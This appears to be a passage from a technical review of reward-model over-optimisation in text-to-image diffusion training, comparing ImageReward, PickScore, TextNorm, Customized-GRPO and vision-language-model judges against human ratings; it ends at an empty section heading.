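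Noise is more worrying when it appears under a preference-trained reward model. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) found that generators trained on ImageReward produced images crowded with detail and covered in high-frequency noise. This happened with ReFL and DRaFT, two training methods that use the reward model's gradient, which shows how to change an image slightly to raise its score. Zhang and colleagues suspected that access to the gradient makes weaknesses in the reward model easier to exploit. However, Fan and colleagues saw over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes when they trained on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" without this gradient or a KL penalty.

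The other early sign of over-optimisation was a loss of variety. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained a generator on 45 animal names, with a CLIP-based predictor of aesthetic ratings as the reward. The images improved at first, then converged on nearly identical high-scoring pictures. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent this. A bonus for dissimilar images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures look overly stylised.

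Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it is an unavoidable result of maximising expected reward. The average score reaches its maximum only when every image the generator makes has the top score. This would be true even if the score perfectly matched the average human rating, so collapse is weak evidence of poor agreement. Noise and fake captions are stronger evidence, because people would mark down any single image that contained them.

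Clark and colleagues also checked whether gains on one reward model carried over to another. The two models, PickScore and HPSv2, are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP network. Training on HPSv2 raised the generator's HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. Much of what a generator learns from a reward model may be specific to that model. The best remedy they tried was to scale down the weights added in fine-tuning, which moves the generator part of the way back to the base model. This worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty, but they judged success by PickScore, not human ratings.

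### Different results from the same reward model

Much of the early work used ImageReward. Xu and colleagues built it by sampling varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts and images, and obtaining valid annotations for 8,878 of them. Annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images by overall preference. Inspectors checked the work, but only one person annotated each prompt, so the model learned from individual rankings rather than averages.

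ImageReward combines image and text features through cross-attention, which lets it relate individual words to parts of the picture. The model overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues kept 70% of its transformer layers fixed. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised pairwise accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%. The CLIP score reached 54.8% on the same test.

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageReward in several ways and had people compare the new images with the original generator's. ReFL updates the generator using the reward model's gradient. RAFT repeatedly generates images and fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring ones.

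| Method | Win rate on real users' prompts | Win rate on harder test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, second round | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, third round | 21.0% | 26.2% |

These human votes show a steep decline as training continues. Poor agreement alone can't explain the decline, because ReFL used the same reward model and beat the original generator. Xu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting and to the limited quality of the images that RAFT trains on. A generator that repeatedly learns from its own output can also reinforce its flaws.

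Zhang and colleagues trained for much longer, using about 1.5 million prompts and continuing until the reward stopped rising, except with RAFT, which diverged. Five raters per comparison then judged images for 400 prompts. The base model, Stable Diffusion 2, scored 0.170 on ImageReward.

| Method | ImageReward score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 1.290 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 1 |
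| DRaFT | 0.818 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training on the base model's images | 0.438 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation between the two orderings is only 0.3. ReFL had by far the highest score but came fourth in the human ranking. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a single pass over 20,000 samples with ReFL improved the images. The contrast fits the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which some training helps and more training harms, but the two experiments also used different generators and prompts. The raters compared each method only with Zhang and colleagues' own, so the order of the other four is inferred from those comparisons. The ranking also doesn't show whether ReFL's images were worse than the base model's.

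### The TIA2 benchmark

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how well reward models judge whether an image matches its prompt. They built the Text-Image Alignment Assessment benchmark, or TIA2, from 550 prompts and 27,500 images, 50 per prompt, all made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts form three sets:

- The comprehensive set has 100 varied prompts from existing collections.
- The counting set has 150 prompts that ask for one to six objects of a single kind, such as "three deer".
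- The composition set has 300 prompts that ask for two different objects, such as a cat and a dog.

Three annotators labelled every image good or bad, or skipped it if they couldn't decide. An image counted as good if at least two annotators called it good, which happened for 42% of images. To calculate rank correlations, Kim and colleagues averaged the three labels, counting a skip as 0.5. They calculated agreement within each prompt. BLIP-2, the only scorer here not used in the earlier experiments, is a network trained on images and text rather than human preferences.

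| Scorer | Spearman, comprehensive | Spearman, counting | Spearman, composition | AUROC, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| PickScore | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The correlations understate how well the scorers rank images, because labels this coarse contain many ties. If half the images for a prompt are good and the annotators are unanimous, a scorer that ranks every good image above every bad one has a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. If a tenth are good, the maximum is about 0.52. AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it is also low on counting, where BLIP-2 is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

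Kim and colleagues also published an AUROC for every counting prompt. Averaging these scores for each number of objects requested shows where the two preference-trained models fail.

| Objects requested | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

ImageReward can detect whether a picture shows two dogs, but with four dogs it does little better than guessing. Counting was also difficult in a separate test by Fan and colleagues, who paired images that people had judged differently and checked which one each model scored higher. ImageReward's scores matched the human judgements in 73.7% of pairs for counting, 79.7% for composition and 86.1% for colour. CLIP and BLIP also did worse on counting than on colour, location or composition.

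### From weak agreement to worse images

Kim and colleagues first tried best-of-n with 16, 64 and 256 images per prompt, using 30 prompts from each set. The generator never changes in this test, so any decline at larger n must come from the scorer's selection. The images selected using BLIP-2 got worse as n increased. Those selected using CLIP sometimes became less realistic, and some selected using ImageReward showed objects that were only partly visible.

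Average quality falls as n grows only if the highest scores tend to go to worse-than-average images. Low agreement alone would not cause this, because a scorer whose ranking had nothing to do with human opinion would in effect choose at random, and average quality would stay the same for any n. The counting results suggest that high scores do go to worse images for some prompts. In 35 of the 146 counting prompts with usable labels, ImageReward's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it scored the bad image higher in most good–bad pairs. For the prompt asking for six aeroplanes, its AUROC was 0.14. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since AUROC is unstable for prompts with few good images, but they are concentrated among prompts for four or more objects.

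The next experiments changed the generator itself, using ten prompts from each set. For supervised fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt, kept the ten with the highest reward and trained the generator to reproduce them, giving more weight to higher scores. They tried several strengths of KL penalty and kept the most successful. For reinforcement learning they used DDPO, which generates new images during training and so can move further from the base model. Images from the resulting generators had missing objects, objects that the prompt didn't mention, the wrong number of objects or the wrong relationships between them.

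Kim and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation occurs especially when the reward model agrees poorly with people. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only four reward models, which also differ in size, architecture and training data. They also used the same reward model for training and for deciding when to stop, choosing the earliest checkpoint at which the largest number of new images outscored the base model's. A poor reward model could therefore do harm through both the training signal and the choice of checkpoint, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

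The evidence that the four scorers made images worse also consists mainly of sample pictures. A convincing demonstration would show human ratings falling over the training steps while the reward rises. Kim and colleagues collected human votes, but used them to test a remedy.

### TextNorm

The remedy, textual normalisation (TextNorm), changes the reward without retraining the reward model. It checks whether an image fits its own prompt better than it fits similar prompts with different meanings.

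1. For a prompt $c_0$, such as "a photo of two dogs", TextNorm uses a set of contrasting prompts $c_1, \dots, c_m$, such as "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Simple rules are often enough for counting prompts. For more complex prompts, GPT-4 writes the alternatives from examples of common generator mistakes.
2. The reward model scores the image $x$ against all of these prompts.
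3. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The new reward is the share of the original prompt:

$$\tilde r(x,c_0) = \frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/T}}{e^{r(x,c_0)/T} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(x,c_i)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly differences between the scores affect the normalised score. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, ImageReward gives an image 0.377 for "a deer and an orange" but 1.097 for "a deer". With three further prompts and $T = 1$, the normalised score is 0.20, the same as if all five prompts fitted equally well. A second image scores highest on the full prompt, at 1.750, and its normalised score is 0.36. PickScore's values for the same images all lie between 0.207 and 0.236, so it needs a much lower temperature to produce noticeable differences.

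Normalisation puts different reward models on the same scale, which makes them easy to combine. Kim and colleagues combined ImageReward and PickScore by taking the mean $\bar r$ of their normalised scores. For the counting and comprehensive sets they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\tilde r_j - \bar r)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of reward models and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two models give scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.04, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reward is 0.56. If both give 0.6, the reward is 0.6. The penalty therefore lowers the reward for an image that exploits a weakness in only one of the models.

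The combined method had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 on the comprehensive set, 0.44 on counting and 0.62 on composition, higher than any of the four original scorers. The biggest improvement was on large numbers of objects. For six objects, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.59 for PickScore. For single objects, however, it was 0.72, down from 0.81.

In an ablation across the whole benchmark, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Normalising it with random prompts reduced this to 0.641, while using prompts written by the language model instead raised it to 0.780, so the choice of contrasting prompts matters. Adding a second reward model to form an ensemble raised the AUROC further, to 0.822. By this measure, the second reward model accounted for most of the improvement.

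Kim and colleagues tuned the temperature and the penalty on TIA2, then reported agreement on the same data. They describe the tuning as light, and tuning two settings can't cause much overfitting on 27,500 images. However, they also chose how to combine the models separately for each set, so the reported agreement is probably somewhat too high.

The human evaluation collected new judgements, although its 30 prompts again came from the benchmark. Three annotators judged 60 sets of four images from each pair of generators. After supervised fine-tuning, the TextNorm generator won about twice as often as it lost on prompt alignment against the base model and the generators trained on ImageReward and PickScore. Its image quality was similar or slightly better. TextNorm also beat all four original scorers on alignment in best-of-n selection, at every value of n.

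These votes are good evidence that a reward with better agreement leads to better-aligned images. They are weaker evidence that the other rewards caused damage, because no vote compared the ImageReward or PickScore generator with the base model. No votes covered generators fine-tuned with CLIP or BLIP-2, which had the lowest agreement on counting.

With DDPO, TextNorm's lead on prompt alignment was even larger, but its images lost some quality. Kim and colleagues suspect that their annotation instructions were the cause. The instructions put alignment first and told annotators to mark an image down for poor quality only if the quality affected alignment. TextNorm's settings were tuned to those labels, and DDPO, the stronger optimiser, may have optimised for alignment alone.

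The formula itself may be a further cause. If a reward model adds the same amount to an image's score whatever the prompt, that amount cancels out of the softmax. This usefully removes any bias towards glossy surfaces, but it also removes any general preference for clean, well-drawn images. Kim and colleagues propose separate rewards for alignment and quality, which would restore that preference.

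## Subject-driven generation: six reward choices compared with people, then trained on

Some image-generation tasks need two separate rewards. In subject-driven generation, the user supplies a prompt and a picture of a particular dog, backpack or toy, and the generator has to put that subject into a new scene. Huang and colleagues measured how well eight automatic scorers agree with people on this task, then trained the same generator six times with rewards drawn from those scorers.

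### Two goals and eight scorers

A generated image has to preserve the subject's identity and follow the prompt. These goals conflict because the easiest way to preserve a subject is to copy the reference picture, including its background. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) warns against reading identity scores alone, because a generator that reproduces its references can score high on them and still respond poorly to new prompts.

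Three of the scorers measure only identity:

- CLIP-I is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the generated image and the reference picture.
- DINO makes the same comparison with vectors from a network that learned from images without captions. It is more sensitive than CLIP-I to differences between subjects of the same class, such as two dogs.
- DINO-Seg, which Huang and colleagues built for this task, cuts the subject out of both pictures before comparing them.

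Two others, CLIP-T and HPSv3, measure how well the image follows the prompt. CLIP-T is CLIPScore under another name. HPSv3 was trained on human choices, so it also responds to general appeal. The remaining three, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are VLM judges that rate both criteria. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Agreement with three expert raters

Three expert annotators rated 200 generated images with varied subjects and prompts, scoring each image from 0 to 5 separately for identity and prompt following. Huang and colleagues averaged the three ratings on each criterion.

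| Scorer | Identity, Spearman | Identity, Pearson | Prompt following, Spearman | Prompt following, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.48 | 0.37 | – | – |
| DINO | 0.65 | 0.42 | – | – |
| DINO-Seg | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | – |
| CLIP-T | – | – | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| HPSv3 | – | – | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

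DINO-Seg and HPSv3 come first on their criteria, but their lead over Gemini is small for a sample of 200. HPSv3's Spearman correlation is 0.76 (approximate 95% interval 0.69 to 0.81), and Gemini's is 0.72 (0.64 to 0.78). Because both scorers rated the same images, the difference between them is estimated more precisely than the overlapping intervals imply, but a difference of 0.04 could still be due to chance. The larger gaps are less likely to be. On identity, CLIP-I's interval (about 0.36 to 0.58) is well below DINO-Seg's (about 0.68 to 0.81).

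Every Pearson correlation is 0.11 to 0.25 lower than the matching Spearman correlation. The scorers put the images in roughly the right order, but the gaps between their scores do not match the gaps between the human ratings. This matters for GRPO because its advantages depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. GPT-4o on identity shows the biggest difference, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63 and a Pearson correlation of 0.38.

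### Why masking the background helps

Removing the background raised DINO's Spearman correlation from 0.65 to 0.75 and its Pearson correlation from 0.42 to 0.60. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) describes how, in a whole-image comparison, a similar background can raise the score of a picture with the wrong subject, and a new background can lower the score of a picture with the right one.

Suppose the reference shows a corgi on a sofa and the prompt asks for it in a basket of wildflowers. One rollout shows the right corgi among the flowers, and another a slightly different corgi on a sofa. A person rating identity would prefer the first, but whole-image DINO may score the second higher because more of the picture matches the reference. All the rollouts in a GRPO group share one reference and one prompt, so a rollout's background resembles the reference mostly when the rollout doesn't follow the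 prompt. An unmasked identity reward can therefore favour rollouts that don't follow the prompt, which works against the other reward.

Masking may not account for the whole improvement, because Huang and colleagues cite the original DINO network for the plain score and its successor, DINOv2, for DINO-Seg. The newer network probably contributes little, since *DSH-Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.451 for DINO and 0.483 for DINOv2, both on whole images. *MaSC* (2026) also found that how a scorer combines the parts of an image matters at least as much as the network that encodes them. Its weakness is the masks, which can be wrong when the subject is small, ambiguous or missing.

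Later papers differ in how they use masks. *DreamVAR* (2026) isolates the subject before computing its identity reward. *DivRL* (2026) follows standard practice in reporting CLIP-I and DINO on whole images, but uses masks for its finer structural measures.

Masking also leaves small defects in the subject itself undetected. Shan and Yin (2026), in *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric*, tested scorers on 100 pairs of pictures in which an inpainting model had redrawn part of the subject. They compared each score with the share of the subject left untouched. The Spearman correlation was 0.121 for DINOv2, −0.004 for CLIP and 0.003 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, against 0.674 for their own point-by-point comparison. Removing the background explained almost none of the gap. The test measures unchanged area rather than human ratings, and people might not mind every change. But a generator could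 presumably omit a logo or a patch of fur without losing much DINO-Seg reward.

### Agreement on other images

Two larger studies found a different order among some of the same scorers. Hu and colleagues collected human ratings for 1,600 pairs of reference and generated images from 17 generators, including UNO, the base model that Huang and colleagues trained. Shan and Yin used 9,441 rated pairs from DreamBench++, a public benchmark, computed the correlation for each of seven generators, and averaged the results. The table gives Spearman correlations for identity.

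| Scorer | Huang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, all generators | Hu and colleagues, UNO only | Shan and Yin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.48 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.43 |
| DINO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 | – |
| DINOv2 | – | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.27 | – |
| Gemini | 0.68 (2.5 Pro) | – | – | 0.48 (Flash) |

CLIP-I does slightly better than either version of DINO on Hu and colleagues' full set, and better than DINOv2 on Shan and Yin's. DINO's clear lead over CLIP-I in the 200-image test may therefore depend on the images or the raters.

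The correlations on UNO's images alone are more relevant to training and much lower. GPT-4o has the highest correlation of the listed scorers across all generators and the lowest on UNO's images. If the 1,600 pairs divide evenly among the generators, each has about 94, and the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The order of the scorers on UNO's images is therefore uncertain, but all of them do worse there than across all generators. Even Hu and colleagues' own scorer, a VLM fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled pairs, fell from a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.677 to 0.385.

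This is the familiar difference between pooled agreement and agreement within a narrower set. UNO's images still vary in subject and prompt, so agreement within one GRPO group could be even lower. Huang and colleagues' correlations are also pooled over prompts, so they are probably higher than their reward models' agreement with people during training.

### Training on the same scorers

UNO is built on FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching model. Huang and colleagues kept its original weights fixed and trained small added matrices on 10,000 filtered examples, with 12 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. All six runs used Customized-GRPO, their variant of GRPO, which changes how the two rewards are combined. They tested the resulting generators on DreamBench, a set of 30 subjects, generating four images per prompt.

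The table shows how well each reward choice agreed with people and the result of training on it. In runs that used two scorers, the first rewarded identity and the second rewarded prompt following.

| Reward | Spearman, identity | Spearman, prompt | DINO after training | CLIP-I after training | CLIP-T after training | HPSv3 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 0.760 | 0.835 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
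| CLIP-I and CLIP-T | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.213 | 5.24 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.678 | 0.732 | 0.281 | 6.92 |
| DINO and CLIP-T | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.287 | 7.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.307 | 7.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.803 | 0.842 | 0.315 | 8.17 |
| DINO-Seg and HPSv3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.812 | 0.862 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

Four of the six runs ended with a lower HPSv3 score than the base model. Huang and colleagues conclude that a reward that does not match human preference can harm training. The table appears to support them strongly. Ranking the rewards by the average of their two Spearman correlations gives the same order as the HPSv3 results, except that Qwen-VL-Max and the pair of CLIP scores tie at 0.495.

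The tied rewards, however, finished far apart, at 6.92 and 5.24. Agreement on a single criterion also predicts the results less well. Qwen-VL-Max agreed with people better than CLIP-T on prompt following, yet the run with DINO and CLIP-T finished with a higher HPSv3 score. CLIP-I had the second-lowest agreement with people on identity, but training on it gave the highest DINO score. With only six runs and one reported result for each, it is hard to know how much of the pattern would hold if the runs were repeated.

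Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned UNO on the same data by ordinary supervised training, with no reward model. Its HPSv3 score fell to 7.43, close to the 7.44 at which the run rewarded by GPT-4o ended. Supervised training works differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but a fall this large can evidently happen without a misaligned reward.

The two runs with CLIP-T raise another doubt, because over-optimisation should at least raise the proxy reward. In the run rewarded by DINO and CLIP-T, both scores fell on the test subjects, DINO from 0.760 to 0.731 and CLIP-T from 0.304 to 0.287. They may have risen on the training examples, but the test results look more like unsuccessful training than successful optimisation of the wrong reward. In the run rewarded by CLIP-I and CLIP-T, CLIP-I rose slightly and CLIP-T fell by almost a third. CLIP-T's poor agreement with people can't fully explain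 this, because a generator that had learned to exploit CLIP-T would score higher on it. High similarity to the reference and low similarity to the prompt suggest that the identity reward outweighed CLIP-T and the generator learned to copy the reference.

### When the reward is also the yardstick

HPSv3 was both the main measure of success and half of the winning reward, so the evaluation is circular. Training on HPSv3 would probably raise the HPSv3 score whether or not people liked the new images better, so the winning score of 8.32 against Gemini's 8.17 is not evidence that DINO-Seg and HPSv3 make the better reward. The DINO column has a similar problem because DINO is closely related to DINO-Seg.

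The usual precaution is to evaluate the generator with scorers that were not used in training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, bases its training reward on text recognition and reserves HPSv3 and two other evaluators for testing. Its human evaluation is much more limited, with one of its authors as the only annotator.

By that standard, the Gemini run is the best supported. It was the only run to improve on the base model in all four test scores, none of which was used as its reward. The run with DINO-Seg and HPSv3 improved three and slightly lowered CLIP-T. The other runs' low HPSv3 scores aren't circular either, because HPSv3 was not among their rewards. They still depend on HPSv3 being a good stand-in for people, and it can't assess identity because it never receives the reference picture.

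### Two rewards in conflict

The lowest HPSv3 score came from a run in which HPSv3 was one of the rewards. In a pilot experiment, Huang and colleagues rewarded identity with DINO and prompt following with HPSv3, and simply added the two advantages:

$$A = w_{\mathrm{id}} A_{\mathrm{id}} + w_{\mathrm{prompt}} A_{\mathrm{prompt}}$$

With equal weights on the prompt and identity rewards, HPSv3 fell from 7.87 to 4.12, while DINO rose to 0.861 and CLIP-I to 0.912. Training was meant to raise HPSv3, so circularity can't explain its fall. Weighting the prompt reward 1.5 times as heavily as the identity reward prevented the collapse, but HPSv3 still ended at 7.56, below the base model's score.

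To find the cause, Huang and colleagues examined 300 groups of 12 rollouts. In 50.2% of the rollouts the rewards conflicted, meaning the image scored above its group's average on one criterion and below it on the other. The two advantages then largely cancel. In one of their examples, an image that fails the prompt gets a combined advantage of 0.1 and an image with the wrong subject gets 0.08, so training slightly reinforces both. They argue that people judge differently, because a single serious flaw makes an image unacceptable however good the rest is.

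Two unrelated rewards would also be expected to disagree half the time, like two independent coin tosses. The figure therefore suggests that the rewards were roughly unrelated within a group rather than opposed, and unrelated rewards need not produce a collapse. If an update could change the probability of each image separately, the expected prompt reward would change in proportion to the covariance between $A$ and $A_{\mathrm{prompt}}$. With equal weights and standardised advantages, this covariance is $1 + r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards. It is positive unless the rewards are exact opposites, so a small update should raise both.

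A real generator can't adjust each image separately, because all images depend on the same weights. Copying the reference raises the identity reward for every prompt, whereas following prompts requires something different each time. The generator may therefore learn to copy much faster than it learns to follow prompts. This would explain why identity rose so far while prompt following fell, but the experiments don't test it.

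Customized-GRPO changes the sum in two ways. It first adds a synergy term:

$$A' = A + \alpha \tanh(A_{\mathrm{id}} \cdot A_{\mathrm{prompt}}), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

With weights of 0.5 each, an image with $A_{\mathrm{id}} = 1.2$ and $A_{\mathrm{prompt}} = -1$ has a weighted sum of 0.1. The synergy term is about −0.42, which lowers the advantage to −0.32, so training now discourages the image. If both advantages are 1, the term raises the total from 1 to 1.38. If both are negative, their product is positive and adding the term would raise the total, so the method subtracts it instead.

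The other change varies the weights during denoising. The prompt reward has a weight of 0.7 in the early steps, which settle the layout, and 0.3 in the final steps, which fill in detail. The identity reward has the remaining weight, 0.3 in the early steps and 0.7 in the final ones.

| How the two rewards are combined | DINO | CLIP-T | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reward | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
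| Plain sum, equal weights | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Plain sum, weights 1 to 1.5 | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Synergy term, equal weights | 0.811 | 0.278 | 7.23 |
| Plain sum, changing weights | 0.795 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| Synergy term, changing weights | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

Changing how the rewards were combined moved the HPSv3 score between 4.12 and 8.32, a wider range than the 5.24 to 8.32 produced by changing the scorers. The two ranges aren't fully comparable, because all six reward choices used Customized-GRPO and the CLIP rewards might have done even worse in a plain sum. Huang and colleagues also call the identity reward DINO in the pilot and DINO-Seg in the main experiments, so a missing mask may have contributed to the collapse. Even so, combining rewards badly can do more harm than choosing a bad reward.

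Measuring agreement one criterion at a time would not have revealed this problem. If the generator copies the reference perfectly, the right identity score is 5, and a reward model that gives it a 5 agrees with people. The problem appears only when the scores are combined. An average rates an image with 5 for identity and 1 for the prompt the same as an image with 3 for both. Hu and colleagues combine the scores in their benchmark with a harmonic mean, which gives 1.67 for the first image and 3 for the second. Researchers would need people's overall ratings of the same images to decide which method is closer to human judgement, and Huang and colleagues collected only separate ratings for identity and prompt.

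Other groups have had the same problem. *Multi-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators on colour, rendered text and PickScore together, notes that conflicting advantages can make the combined update noisy, and that scaling the update down weakens the noise without changing its direction. In *GD²PO*, a method for language models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave out rollouts whose advantages have opposite signs, or those in which too much of the signal cancels. The first rule is stricter, and would discard about half the rollouts if the two rewards were as unrelated as those in the pilot. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference reward with separate penalties for unwanted additions and observed reward hacking.

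### What the human comparison tested

Huang and colleagues also asked eight annotators to compare the base model with the final generator, which was trained with DINO-Seg and HPSv3. For each of 200 combinations of subject and prompt, annotators saw one image from each model, in random positions, and could declare a tie.

| Question | Trained generator preferred | Base model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
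| Similarity to the reference subject | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Match to the prompt and overall visual quality | 50% | 22% | 28% |

These votes avoid the circularity of the HPSv3 score and are good evidence that this run improved the images. The question behind the result the paper labels "prompt following" also asked about visual quality, so the result doesn't isolate prompt following. CLIP-T was slightly lower after training, so the annotators may have been responding mainly to better-looking pictures.

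The comparison doesn't show how much of the winning generator's advantage came from its choice of reward and how much from the way Customized-GRPO combines rewards. The annotators also saw no images from the generators trained on CLIP scores, Qwen-VL-Max or GPT-4o, so the evidence that these misaligned rewards made the images worse comes entirely from automatic scorers. Another 200 comparisons for each of these runs would have tested this directly, with little effort compared with the main training run, which took 80 hours on eight GPUs.

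## How closely frontier vision-language models match human judges

As of late 2026, the best VLM judges choose the same image as people in roughly 75% to 80% of pairs where people have a clear preference. They are much worse at recognising when people see no real difference between two images.

### A benchmark of clear preferences

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test. It used pairs of images in which one was verifiably worse on prompt alignment, safety or quality, for instance because an inpainting model had distorted a person's hands. It also checked whether judges scored people from different demographic groups equally for the same job. GPT-4o was the best judge on average, while small CLIP-based scorers beat open VLMs on alignment and image quality.

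Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, set a harder test with newer generators. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, sequences that mix text and images, and reasoning with images. For the first three tasks, they built the pairs as follows:

1. Several generators, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4, responded to the same prompts.
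2. Nine VLM judges compared each pair twice, once in each order. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, which means 17 of the 18.
3. Three professional annotators compared each remaining pair without knowing which model had produced which response.
4. Hu and colleagues removed pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating near the middle of the scale or a tied majority vote. About half of the annotated pairs remained.

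On those pairs, annotators agreed 95.3% of the time for image generation and 96.3% for editing, excluding ties. These figures are high partly because the last step removed pairs that people disagreed about or found too close to call. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), reviewers also examined disagreements and corrected judgements where they thought it necessary. A new annotator judging unfiltered pairs would probably agree with other annotators less often.

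Filtering out easy pairs lowers the judges' accuracy, while filtering out pairs without a clear human preference raises it. The results are therefore useful for comparing judges but don't show how often a judge would be right on unfiltered pairs.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
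| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%. With 1,000 pairs per task, each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points. GPT-4o, the best judge in 2024, is now far behind. The preference-trained reward models scored even lower on text-to-image pairs, with 60.2% for HPSv3, 58.6% for PickScore and 54.0% for ImageReward. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of them were trained on images from much older generators and judge newer ones less accurately.

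All the leading judges were less accurate when comparing two images from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of such text-to-image pairs, compared with 79.7% when the images came from different generators. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 59.1% and 71.0%. The same-generator figures are more relevant to training, because all the rollouts in a GRPO group come from one generator. Without ties, an accuracy of 70.4% corresponds to a Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.41.

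Across the four tasks, a majority vote over nine judgements from the same model raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models tested by about one point and did not improve Qwen3-VL's. Voting would have removed many of the errors if most were random, so these models mostly repeat their mistakes, and repeated mistakes add up during training.

### Scores since then

Training a small VLM as a judge has raised accuracy more than using a newer general model. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, started with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that had scored 60.0% on the benchmark's text-to-image pairs. Their judge describes both images, then checks claims about them against those descriptions before scoring. After training on human comparisons and other data, it reached 80.2% on text-to-image pairs and 78.1% on editing pairs. Without training, the structured instructions added only 3.8 points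 on a sample of the editing pairs, so most of the improvement probably came from training.

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its own marking scheme for each prompt. It chooses the criteria, gives each a weight, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores. The nine-billion-parameter version reached 72.0% on text-to-image pairs and 75.4% on editing.

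GRPO needs a score for every image, and judges are often less accurate when they score images than when they compare them. In *VIEScore2* (2026), scores from GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model than GPT-5, ranked only 61.4% of the text-to-image pairs correctly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 59.4% of pairs when it compared the two images but on only 26.5% when it scored them separately. Since guessing would give 50%, many of the separate scores must have been ties that counted as errors. A second figure of 58.0% for separate scoring probably reflects a more lenient treatment of ties.

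### PixelBench and the ten raters

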